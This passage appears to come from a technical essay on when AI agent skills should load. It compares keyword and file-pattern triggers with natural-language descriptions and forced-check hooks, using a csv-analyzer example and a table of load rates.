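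- Add a profit-margin column to `q4_results.xlsx`.
- Make the margins in `q4_results.xlsx` update when I change a price.

The first request suits `csv-analyzer`. The second needs formulas, but the skill's procedure computes fixed numbers with a Python script. The file, its folder and probably the agent's first action are the same for both requests, so any condition that checks only those gives the same result. A model can tell the requests apart by reading them.

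A rule that matches the keyword "chart" misses "plot", "graph" and the Spanish "gráfico", and it fires on "chart the history of this project". Adding keywords catches more requests, but each new one may also match requests it shouldn't. With a natural-language description, the author can write "any request for a chart from tabular data" once, and the model can apply it to wording, languages and situations the author never considered.

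Prose also suits the people who write skills, most of whom, according to Anthropic, are subject experts and not engineers. A lawyer can describe when a contract needs a certain review but may not be able to write a regular expression for it, or notice when one is wrong. The description is also the only activation condition that every compatible harness can use, because the shared format has no field for a deterministic trigger.

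The case for natural-language descriptions should get stronger as models improve. Anthropic expects that skill authors may eventually need to describe only a skill's purpose, because the model will work out the procedure. That prediction is about what a skill does, not when it should load, but a model that can infer a procedure from a description should also be good at judging which requests the skill fits. Newer models would then apply the same description more accurately, while a file pattern would still match only the files its author specified.

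Spence found that, without a hook, Sonnet 4.5 nearly always loaded the right skill when the request contained a distinctive term such as `$state`. It did so about 20% to 40% of the time for ordinary phrasing, and almost never for indirect requests such as "My component re-renders too much". Spence concludes that the model was doing something close to keyword matching. If so, the prose conditions lost much of their advantage over a keyword rule.

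But when a hook forced the same model to compare the request with each skill's description, it chose the right skill for all 22 standard requests. The model could recognise a match, so its weakness was that it didn't always make the comparison unprompted. Newer models may do so more often without a hook.

Suppose a user writes "Email `q4_results.xlsx` to the auditors." $F$ is 1 because the message contains an Excel file name, so the hook loads a data analysis skill even though the request involves no analysis. Under the skill's description, the user must need to "explore, transform or visualize" the file. Emailing it is none of these, so a model that reads the description can choose not to load the skill.

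Now suppose the user asks for the profit-margin column. $F$ is 1 again in every run, and this time that is correct. A model that reads the description may still decide that it doesn't need the skill and then overwrite the original.

### Combining patterns and prose

A harness that combines a pattern with a description can require both to apply, as `paths` does, or load the skill if either one applies.

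Take the earlier example of 20 requests that need `csv-analyzer` and 100 near-misses, where the agent loads the skill for 95% of the first group and 20% of the second. Suppose a file pattern matches 18 of the 20 and 40 of the 100, and that the model decides in the same way whether or not the pattern matches:

| Rule for loading the skill | Correct loads, out of 20 | Wrong loads, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
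| Description alone | 19 | 20 |
| Pattern and description | about 17 | 8 |
| Pattern or description | about 20 | 52 |

Requiring both conditions prevents more than half of the wrong loads but misses two additional suitable requests. Accepting either one misses almost no suitable requests but loads the skill for about half of the near-misses. Requiring both suits a skill that could do damage if it loaded wrongly, such as one that deletes old records. Accepting either suits a short, harmless procedure that the agent must not miss.

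When a skill's trigger fires in ReSkill, its full text enters the context, including a `when_to_use` statement of up to 25 words. The model then decides whether to follow the advice, whereas an agent choosing from a catalogue has to pick a skill before reading its full text. Once the trigger has fired, the model can't miss the skill by failing to open it, and it can still ignore advice that doesn't fit. Every match adds the full text to the context, which is manageable in ReSkill because each skill has at most 500 characters. A SKILL.md of 1,200 tokens would add much more.

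With a forced check, software makes the agent consider the description when a specified event occurs, and the agent then uses its full understanding to judge whether its condition is met.

An author can also split the skill. In `csv-analyzer`, only the instruction to leave the original file unchanged has to hold every time, and a backup hook can ensure that a copy survives, whatever the user asks for. The other four steps help the agent do the analysis well, so they can stay in the skill, with a description of when they apply. If the agent occasionally misses them, the user gets a less careful chart but doesn't lose a file.
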